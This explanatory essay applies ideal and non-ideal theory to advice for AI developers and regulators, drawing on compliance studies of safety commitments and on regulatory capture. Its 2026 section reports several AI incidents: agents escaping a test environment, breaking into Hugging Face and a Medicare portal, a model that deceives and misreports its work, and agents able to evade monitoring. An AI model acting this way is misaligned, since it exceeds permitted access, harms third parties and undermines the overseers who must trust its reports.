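# Ideal and Non-Ideal Assumptions in Advice to AI Developers and Regulators

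## What does advice to AI developers and regulators assume about them?

Researchers, officials and campaigners advise both frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments and agencies that oversee them. Much of this advice is a rule with a condition attached, such as "stop training if you cannot meet safeguard X". Whether such a rule does any good depends on what its recipients want and can do, and on how others behave. Political philosophers, who faced the same difficulty with theories of justice, call the assumption that the relevant actors are willing and able to do what they should "ideal", and the assumption that some of them are unwilling or unable "non-ideal". Advice about AI usually relies on one of these assumptions without stating it.

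Suppose safeguard X is security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model. The developer then has to want to comply, even when the model is half trained and the security work is late. It has to be able to tell whether it meets the condition, which is hard because security staff can report only on the attacks they have tried, and the company's employees are judging their own company's project. It needs enough money to pause while still paying for chips and engineers. Its rivals also have to refrain from using the pause to overtake it. If they do overtake it, the company loses its lead, and the world may get much the same model a few months later from a firm with weaker security.

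### Four kinds of assumption

Advice to AI developers and regulators makes four kinds of assumptions. Motive assumptions concern what the recipient wants. Capacity assumptions concern the recipient's skill, staff, money, information and legal power. Compliance assumptions concern whether everyone else the rule applies to follows it (full compliance) or only some do (partial compliance). Background assumptions concern facts that no party can change in the time available, such as how fast the technology is moving or whether a test exists yet for the thing the rule mentions.

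The four kinds need different remedies. Fines or publicity may persuade a reluctant developer, but they don't help one that cannot measure its own security, which needs better tests and more people. None of these remedies helps a willing and competent developer whose competitors ignore the rule, because it needs something that binds those competitors. The table applies the four kinds to the training rule and to another common recommendation, that governments should require developers to get a license before they train or release a frontier model.

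| Kind of assumption | "Stop training if you cannot meet safeguard X" | "License frontier models" |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's motives | The developer puts the safeguard ahead of its launch date | The agency will refuse an unsafe model even when ministers want the investment |
| Recipient's capacities | Staff can tell whether the company meets X, and the company can pay for a pause | The agency can hire people able to judge a model, see the developer's test results and lawfully refuse |
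| Other actors' compliance | Rivals do not use the pause to overtake | Developers apply and report truthfully, and other countries do not offer a home without licences |
| Background conditions | A test for X exists, and there is time to build the safeguard | Officials can recognise in advance which models need a licence |

People often recommend licensing because they doubt developers' motives. This advice depends less on those motives, but it also depends on the licensing agency's motives and abilities, and it still requires developers to be honest about what they know.

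### Who receives the advice

For the best-known frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a rule like the one about safeguard X usually takes the form of a frontier safety framework, a policy the developer publishes on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The developer tests a model for, say, the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and commits to having the matching safeguards in place before going further if the model crosses a stated threshold. Because the same company writes the rule, applies it and judges whether it has complied, the rule relies more on the motive assumption than it would if an outsider judged compliance.

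Regulators are a more mixed group. Some advice is for agencies that a new law would create, and some is for existing agencies that would stretch their powers over consumer protection or product safety to cover AI. Governments are harder still to treat as one recipient, because a government that regulates AI may also buy it, for its armed forces or its tax office, and may want its own country's companies to win. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, already described governments as increasingly seeing AI as a strategic industry, worth large subsidies for national champions. Advice that begins "governments should" tends to be written with the regulating ministry in mind, though the ministries that buy AI may want something different.

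The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists chip suppliers, standard-setting organisations, international bodies, academia and the media among the other actors who can shape advanced AI, each by its own means. Any one piece of advice assumes that most of them will comply. The review uses the term "strategic parameters" for the features of the world on which the choice of intervention depends: what the technology will be able to do, who is likely to build and use it, and when government action has a chance of working. It holds that different views about these parameters underlie different plans for what to do. Two advisers who agree on values and on the danger can therefore still recommend opposite things.

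### Rawls's two assumptions

The terms "ideal" and "non-ideal" come from the philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Rawls wanted to know which principles would govern a perfectly just society, and he divided the theory into two parts to make the problem manageable. Ideal theory assumes strict compliance, meaning that everyone acts justly and does their share to uphold just institutions. It also assumes favourable circumstances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* says exclude conditions such as citizens being too hungry to reason morally, or nations struggling with famine or the collapse of their states. Non-ideal theory addresses what to do when either assumption fails.

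Rawls admitted that the non-ideal problems are the pressing ones, which people meet in everyday life, but argued that starting with the ideal is the only way to grasp them systematically. Philosophers still dispute that claim. Rawls's caution about applying the ideal principles when the assumptions fail gets less attention. The people who chose those principles did not have injustice in mind, Rawls wrote, so "it is possible that they no longer hold".

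One of Rawls's cases shows how a rule can change with the assumption about whether people comply. Rival religious sects are collecting weapons for a civil war, and the government forbids possession. Finding weapons in someone's house is enough to convict, unless the owner can show that another person put them there. Lack of intent is no defence, because allowing it would make the law unenforceable. This law would be plainly unjust in a society where people comply. When armed bands are forming, citizens might accept it as the smaller loss of liberty, provided the penalties are not too severe. Both verdicts rest on the liberty of the ordinary citizen, and they differ because other people behave differently.

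Rawls also divided non-ideal theory into two parts. One adjusts to natural limits and historical accidents, for which nobody is to blame, and the other responds to wrongdoing. Rawls thought these were very different problems, and the distinction also applies to AI regulation. A regulator with no engineers able to read a safety evaluation has a different problem from one whose engineers are reading an evaluation that the developer has doctored, even though both may approve the same dangerous model.

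The four kinds of assumption used here subdivide Rawls's two. Strict compliance covers both the recipient's motives and everyone else's conduct, and favourable circumstances cover both capacities and background conditions. Rawls had no need to separate them because his principles were for a whole society at once, whereas an adviser has a particular reader. The adviser may persuade that reader, or choose one who is already persuaded, but the reader's rivals will probably never read the advice.

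### Three meanings of "ideal theory"

Later philosophers used the word more broadly. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, distinguished three contrasts that writers had conflated as a result.

One version of the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory is Rawls's own, between full and partial compliance. It raises the question of what someone ought to do when others do not do their part. Valentini thinks no single answer fits every case, and gives three examples. Sandra is rich in an unjust society and gives away her fair share, the amount that would end poverty if all the rich gave the same. The others do not, and since she could help many more people at little cost to herself, it seems she should give more. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week. His fair share seems enough, because the campaign lacks people and more hours from him would change little. Jason could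 protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but nobody will join him and protesting alone would only bring him hostility, so perhaps he need not protest at all.

A developer considering whether to pause alone could resemble any of the three. If it has a long lead and rivals copy its practices, extra restraint may do a lot of good, as Sandra's extra giving does. If its rivals are equally advanced and indifferent to what it does, it is closer to Jason. Which case applies depends on its rivals and can't be determined from the wording of the safeguard.

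Valentini's second contrast, between utopian and realistic theory, concerns how far principles should adjust to feasibility, meaning whether an actor would bring something about if it tried, and how probably. At the utopian end, the philosopher G. A. Cohen held that justice does not depend on facts at all. At the realistic end, political realists want theory to start from selfishness, corruption and existing power. The last contrast is between end-state theory, which describes the finished arrangement, and transitional theory, which describes the steps toward it.

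A proposal can be ideal in one of these senses and non-ideal in another. A plan for a world AI agency with inspectors and heavy penalties is non-ideal about compliance, because it assumes that some companies would otherwise break the rules. The same plan is close to utopian if no great power would sign the treaty, and it is an end-state plan if it does not explain who signs first. Calling a proposal "idealistic" without saying more is therefore of little use, because the critic may mean that companies will cheat, that governments will not agree, or that there is no first step, and a reply to one of these charges does not answer the others.

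### Idealisation and simplification

All advice leaves things out, which is not a fault in itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, as Valentini reports, distinguishes abstraction, or simplification, which omits detail, from idealisation, which asserts something false. In advice, an idealisation is a false assumption that makes developers or regulators seem better than they are, such as that the company will report its own failures promptly or that the agency understands what it is licensing.

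"Stop training if you cannot meet safeguard X" treats a company of thousands as a single decision-maker. This simplification is often harmless, because the rule is the same whether the chief executive or a safety committee gives the order. But the rule also omits whether anyone in the company would give the order against the wishes of its investors. That omission becomes an idealisation when the rule works only if the missing detail turns out well. Suppose the chief executive would overrule the safety committee. Advice that would still do some good in that case merely leaves out a detail, while advice that would do none relies on a false, favourable assumption about the company that it leaves unstated.

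Valentini makes a similar point about capacities with the example of a soldier. A theory of what a soldier ought to do on the battlefield has to include the fear and confusion soldiers face there, or it addresses a different question. The staff who decide whether a training run may continue will presumably also be under pressure, with incomplete test results and a launch date to meet.

### How the distinction entered writing on AI

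Dafoe's agenda defined AI governance as the effort to make it more likely that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support and organisational home they need to do so for everyone's benefit. Of the four kinds, these are mostly motives and capacities. Advice normally assumes that people already have them, but Dafoe wanted the field to help bring them about.

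The agenda then divided the work into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to parts of building a city. Studying the technical landscape is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like examining the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses. "AI ideal governance" is like drawing up the best master plan, the one these groups would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe argued that such a plan gives people something to steer toward, and that a shared and attractive vision makes cooperation easier. The agenda called this cluster the least developed.

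Supporters of ideal governance have since defended it against complaints that it is dangerous, discouraging and useless for action. They argue that blueprints need not dictate how everyone lives, that planners can revise them, that a positive goal gives policy a direction, and that it is unfair to expect every blueprint to come with a legislative programme. These replies seem right as far as they go. But one of the supporters' sample questions is what a private laboratory committed to AI safety would put in its constitution, which assumes the laboratory's motive. Even an excellent answer could give a regulator no information about a laboratory that lacks that commitment.

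Dafoe's ideal cluster takes some account of motives. Dafoe wants proposals that suit the interests of powerful parties and remain politically stable. He expects cooperation to be more likely if the parties see a strong common interest, trust each other, agree on what counts as compliance, can check it quickly, lose little when another party cheats, and have little to gain by cheating. He judged AI worse placed than other fields on the last four conditions. He thought it might do better on common interest, if governments came to fear the worst risks, and on trust, because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative for an arms race. He made that judgement in 2018, four years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Advice can stay in circulation after the background conditions it depends on have changed.

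The agenda's options for an international agency show how hard it is to avoid assuming compliance. An agency that only set safety standards would depend on developers and states to follow them. A stronger one might check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, or enforce the rules itself. The strongest would take over the dangerous development and hold a monopoly on it. Each step relies less on developers' goodwill but requires great powers to hand over more authority, and the last would also need someone to "ensure competence and good motivation" in the agency, in Dafoe's words.

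Checking assumptions about developers and regulators means asking who the relevant actors are, what their interests are and what they can do. *Governing the AI Revolution*, the announcement of a talk by Dafoe at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), puts these questions under AI politics. In slides for another talk, Dafoe (2019) listed policy, the translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term action, separately from ideal governance. This division is sensible as long as someone brings the parts back together, because a recommendation taken directly from ideal governance skips the questions about the actors.

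Algorithmic fairness research tries to stop automated decisions, such as those in hiring or parole, from treating groups of people unjustly. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most technical work in the field is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers describe a fair world, perhaps one in which sex makes no difference to admissions. They then use that description to measure how far two groups are from parity, and adjust the algorithm until the gap shrinks.

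They argue that such a number misses any injustice that the ideal overlooked, and does not explain the gap or establish who ought to close it. The last problem comes from assuming strict compliance, since a theory in which everybody does their duty offers no guidance to a person whose predecessors did not. Their most concrete evidence comes from earlier work by Lipton and others with real data on graduate admissions to a computer science programme. An algorithm that had to admit men and women at equal rates, without looking at sex, did so by favouring subfields that women already tended to choose, such as human-computer interaction. Women applying in machine learning, where they were scarce, were worse off even though the metric improved.

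Fazelpour and Lipton also reinterpret a set of theorems which prove that several fairness measures generally cannot all hold at once. They take the theorems to show only what one actor can do alone, whereas some readers conclude that fairness is impossible. The measures depend on people's attributes, their group, their actual outcomes and the algorithm's predictions, and the decision-maker controls only the predictions. A frontier developer is in a comparable position, since it controls its own training runs but not the state of the AI race.

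They also warn that a company's motives affect how it uses fairness metrics. Researchers offered the metrics as tools for finding problems, but some companies, with profits to protect and critics to answer, used them as proof that their systems were fair. The hiring firm Pymetrics advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on a single measure. The metric's designers had in effect assumed that its users would want to know the truth. Companies could similarly use a published safety threshold as proof that their systems are safe.

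Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, examined why people who study AI ethics keep producing ideal theory, a question Fazelpour and Lipton had not addressed. Estrada follows the philosopher Charles Mills in defining ideal theory as a reliance on idealised models that pushes the actual to the margins, and traces the habit to several features of the field. Almost everyone in it is a novice at something, and scholars from different disciplines can agree that fairness is a virtue much more easily than they can agree on what it requires in a given case. The technology industry also funds much of the work, and abstraction lets scholars avoid awkward questions about the companies concerned. Estrada does not measure how much either pressure explains, and philosophers with no industry funding have produced plenty of ideal theory too. But the funding pressure is directly relevant to advice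 to frontier developers, because an adviser who depends on a developer for money or access has a reason not to write that the developer may be unwilling to comply.

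## How far do AI developers keep their promises?

The rule about safeguard X assumes a developer that is willing and able to comply. Nobody outside a company can observe its willingness, but since 2023 the main developers have made a long list of public promises about safety, and researchers have checked many of them. Their studies show fairly well which promises developers kept, but much less about why they did not keep the others. The reasons matter to an adviser because unwillingness and inability need different remedies.

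### Checking promises against published documents

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

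The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four, although Apple signed a year after the first group and had only five months before the cut-off. The breakdown by commitment is more useful to an adviser than the ranking. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven earned nothing. (Wang and colleagues also report an average of 22.9%, which does not match their own company scores.) Companies scored highest on watermarking AI-made sound and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of them made no such models and passed by default.

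The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding. The signatories, initially sixteen and later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and the highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

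Some signatories published their frameworks late. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices, which is probably why other counts say eight companies failed to keep their promise.

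Publishing a document is about the easiest promise a company can make, so the document's content matters more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, deliberately set a bar that a young industry could hardly meet, because other industries took decades to develop these practices. The scores measure how much a company has promised and how firmly, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still come last.

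The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, covers conduct as well as promises. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ in planning for AI that could escape human control.

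Reviewers weighted the indicators behind these grades as they saw fit, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that rejects that call may lose credit without having broken any promise. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach. This objection has some merit, because a filter on a company's own servers does little once people can run the model elsewhere. But Mistral knew how it released its models when it signed the Seoul commitments, and in July 2026 it still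 had no framework.

### What public documents cannot show

A score of zero from Wang and colleagues can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight White House commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reason not to disclose some of the other work, since publishing detailed defences against theft would help thieves. Large companies also have more staff to write blog posts and technical reports. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap may be a difference in how much the companies publish.

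Company documents can also make a developer's conduct look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It records that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice, based on Anthropic's own answer to the institute's survey. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

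A more basic problem with all these studies is that they don't compare what companies did with what they would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues could establish that a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, but not whether it does so because of the promise. If the company was already running those tests in 2022, a perfect score shows that it promised what it was going to do anyway, which is little help in predicting whether it would follow unwelcome advice.

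The ranking also depends on what evidence the scorer considers. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), because Meta's text has more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Another tracker, AI Lab Watch, also counts safety research and model cards, and it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

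### Evidence from 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 made public much more than companies usually publish, mostly about OpenAI. That summer two of its models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, Fortune (2026) reported. It then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to isolate its test environments and monitor its agents more closely. OpenAI says it held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August under stricter requirements.

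In the same weeks, OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet tighter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI accepted a setback because of a threshold it had written for itself, but the threshold did not stop the model, and the company went on planning a limited release.

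On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. It was also better in ways that customers would have noticed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it gave up less easily when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, when observers expected the company to go public.

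This is real evidence of willingness, but it is limited because a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would soon have found out. A model that served its buyers perfectly but endangered everyone else would be a harder test of OpenAI's motives. It is still unknown whether the company would shelve such a model.

OpenAI was also fairly open about its failures. According to an October Fortune report, by 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. This counts in its favour because publishing them made the company look worse than staying silent would have, although reporters and governments were already asking questions by then.

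The Medicare breach may count the other way. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. The magazine Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay could include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell the Australians. The fault was mostly a lack of capacity if OpenAI spent nearly all of that time searching through records of what its agents had done, but it was one of motive if the company knew in June or July and waited. The dates of the breach and the notification do not show which happened, and Rai reported in late September that the company was still reviewing its models' actions and could find more incidents.

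METR's findings support the explanation from capacity. In October 2026 it reported that the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents did not cover everything and that an agent could get around it in several ways. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research, had tested the system for three weeks with deep access. OpenAI has since described much wider monitoring and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. That OpenAI built the system and let outsiders look for holes in it suggests that it wanted to know what its agents were doing but was unable to find out.

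There is less inside evidence about the other developers, and it is just as mixed. While OpenAI was pausing in August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An outsider could attribute that to better safeguards or to less willingness to stop. Earlier, as the Future of Life Institute recounts, Anthropic had stood by a stated limit and lost a Pentagon contract. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Yet Anthropic could not see what its customer did within that limit. When journalists asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used.

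### Why a broken promise is weak evidence of bad motives

If a developer promises that outside experts will test every model before release, then releases one before they finish testing it, the promise may have been for show. There are at least four other possible explanations, all with documented examples.

The developer may have feared that rivals would overtake it while it waited for the testers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. Because all four did so, shared pressure seems a more likely cause than each company separately becoming less scrupulous. This inference is uncertain, since four companies that simply wanted the revenue would behave the same way.

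The promise may instead have been harder to keep than it looked. A developer that promises to keep risk below a threshold has to be able to measure that risk. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that for loss of control, most of them described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

Vague wording is another cause, and in these cases the developer may not have broken its promise. The White House text commits companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the exploitation of children there. A stricter scorer could just as reasonably have refused the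 point. The Seoul pledge to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it is also vague. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. People could honestly disagree about whether that was compatible with the pledge, because the answer depends on whether use by a company's own staff is deployment and whether the company's earlier tests were enough.

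Finally, the people who promised may have left. Inflection AI made its White House commitments in July 2023 under its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In March 2024 Suleyman and most of the staff went to Microsoft, and Inflection turned to a different business. Its score of 36.7% at the end of 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2023. The Biden administration, which had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, also left office in January 2025 without setting up any way to check on them.

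These explanations excuse less than they seem to, because what a developer can do depends partly on how fast it chooses to go. OpenAI could not see everything its agents did in July 2026, but it had decided how widely to use them before the monitoring was good enough. Developers could often have built a missing safeguard if they had moved more slowly, and their pace reflects what they want as well as what their rivals are doing. So an adviser who hears that a safeguard was technically impossible should ask whether six more months would have made it possible.

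### Evidence that would separate unwilling from unable

One useful clue is whether somebody else has already done the thing. Stelling and colleagues worked out what a company would score if its framework copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median. The gap between this ceiling and the typical company varies a great deal with the subject:

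| Part of the framework | Best of all twelve combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

Where even the best provisions are weak, as with setting and measuring limits, the industry probably doesn't know how to do much better yet. But a governance measure such as appointing a senior executive to be responsible for risk requires no scientific discovery, and banks have done it for years. Yet the median score on that criterion was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Inability is hard to accept as the explanation, at least for the large companies. Small firms have a better excuse, and a framework that copies everyone's best provisions might still take more resources than any one company has.

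The timing of a revision also helps in judging it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published the final framework without those thresholds. xAI may have concluded on technical grounds that the numbers were badly chosen. But removing a limit just after crossing it, without giving a reason, deserves much more suspicion than revising one before the company has a model near it.

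An adviser can also look at what a company does after it discovers a failure. How soon it discovers the failure depends on monitoring and staff, but management almost entirely controls how soon the company then discloses it. Regulators who want to learn about motives should ask for both dates. OpenAI's framework also lets its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. The number of overrides, with the reasons, would be more useful than another page of principles. Outsiders rarely get such records. Auditors and whistleblowers could supply them, but by mid-2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI, out of the nine companies in the index, had published a whistleblowing policy. Laws in California and elsewhere now penalize companies for breaking some of these promises, which may lead to the disclosure of more records.

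The strongest evidence about why developers fail to comply would come from changing one condition and observing the result. If a developer is given the tests or security engineers it says it lacks and still does not comply, lack of capacity was not the main obstacle. If its rivals are bound by the same rule and it then complies readily, competition was the main obstacle. Nobody has deliberately run such an experiment, although a law that takes effect on a fixed date for only some developers comes close. A more modest step would also help. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company report, six months after making a commitment, what it did about each part and whether it did anything it would not have done otherwise.

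### What an adviser can assume about a frontier developer

Developers differ enough to affect the advice. The next table gives the share of White House indicators that each company met, the score of its published framework, and its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in July 2026.

| Developer | White House commitments | Framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
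| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | none published | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | none published | F |

The first three are so close that their order means little. The others score much lower, partly because of missing information. Reviewers often had almost no information about DeepSeek and Mistral, and in one area they disagreed about whether the absence of reported incidents should count in a company's favor. Chinese developers also work under binding national rules and have less reason to publish voluntary policies. Rankings change quickly, too. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Assumptions about a particular developer should therefore be dated, and checked again when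 its leadership or framework changes.

An adviser may reasonably assume that a developer in the leading group wants to avoid a disaster and will carry out safeguards that are cheap or that its customers would also want. The developer will probably stop work for some weeks when one of its own models has just done something alarming. The adviser should not assume that the developer knows what its systems are doing at all times, that it will promptly tell those affected, or that it will keep an open-ended promise to stop while its rivals continue. In the case of the rule about safeguard X, such a company might well pause after someone had stolen its model's weights. It is much more doubtful that it would pause beforehand because its own security staff warned that someone could steal them.

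Even the first of these assumptions is unsupported for the developers at the bottom of the table. Their motives may be no worse than the other developers', but reviewers found no procedure at xAI by which crossing a threshold would affect a release, and Mistral and DeepSeek have published no thresholds. Advice that begins "if your safeguards fall short" assumes that the company has decided which safeguards it needs, and these companies have given outsiders little reason to think they have.

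## Can regulators be assumed to be public-spirited and capable?

Advisers who doubt that a developer will restrain itself often conclude that governments should require it to. Suppose a legislature takes this advice and bans companies from training any model whose weights they cannot protect from a foreign intelligence service. To enforce the ban, an official has to order a company to stop training, perhaps while a minister is trying to persuade it to build a new data centre. The official's agency also has to know enough about computer security to defend the order in court against the company's engineers.

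### Officials have interests too

Public choice theory extends to people in government the usual assumption in economics that people pursue their own interests. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his work on it, objected to comparing real markets full of self-interested people with imaginary governments run by selfless ones. A company manager who wants income, status and a quiet life will still want them after joining the civil service. Politicians want to win elections, and agency heads want larger budgets and fewer scandals.

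Many officials care a great deal about their work, but incentives can sway even those who are not corrupt. An adviser should therefore ask what would happen to an official who followed the advice. If the official blocks a dangerous model, the company and its customers will complain, and nobody will thank the official for preventing a disaster. If the official approves it, they will be blamed only if something goes wrong and somebody traces it to the approval. These incentives favour approval, but others can favour refusal or delay. Critics of drug regulators often complain that an agency is blamed for approving a harmful drug but not for the deaths of patients waiting for a good one. An AI agency would probably lean towards whichever mistake the public notices less, and that preference could change after the first serious accident.

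### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. In the classic account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Regulation can fail to serve the public when the gains from weakening it are concentrated and the costs are dispersed. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five frontier developers $200 million a year and prevent $10 of harm a year to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having because it would prevent $3 billion of harm for $1 billion. But each developer would profit from spending up to $200 million to defeat it, while a citizen with $10 at stake has little reason to write to a senator. The five companies can also agree on a joint position, while each citizen can leave the writing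 to someone else, so legislators hear mostly from the companies.

Regulators need information, and the industry has most of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. A developer can influence policymakers without lying, by choosing which tests to present and which risks to discuss first.

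Staff also move between regulators and developers. Most people who can judge a frontier model work for a developer or could easily do so. An official who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be lenient, and one who has just left a developer may still see the problem as former colleagues do. An agency that refuses to hire such people will have trouble finding anyone who understands the models.

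In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) agrees that regulatory capture need not involve corruption, but doubts that AI companies are the main danger. Ball argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, while AI threatens the incomes of many other groups, including lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies. All of these groups could turn to a central AI regulator for protection. A lawyers' association, for example, might ask it to stop models from giving legal advice, and present this as consumer safety.

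Capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In Stigler's model, established companies want strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply with them. Google could easily pay $50 million to obtain a licence, but a typical start-up could not. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, adds that sincere campaigners can help established companies by persuading lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm. Industry lobbyists then shape the resulting controls to raise their rivals' costs. An industry that would rather have no rules will push for weaker ones, so an adviser who wants to guard against capture has to know which kind is more likely.

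### What experts and lobbying records show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people who work on American AI policy. It counts a policy as regulatory capture only if the policy harms the public interest and results from industry influence, which excludes good rules that companies lobbied for and bad rules that governments wrote unaided. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 with present and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

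Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned officials' deference to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, the opposite of Stigler's prediction. One described efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold for stricter duties. Yet most did not think that industry had already captured American policy.

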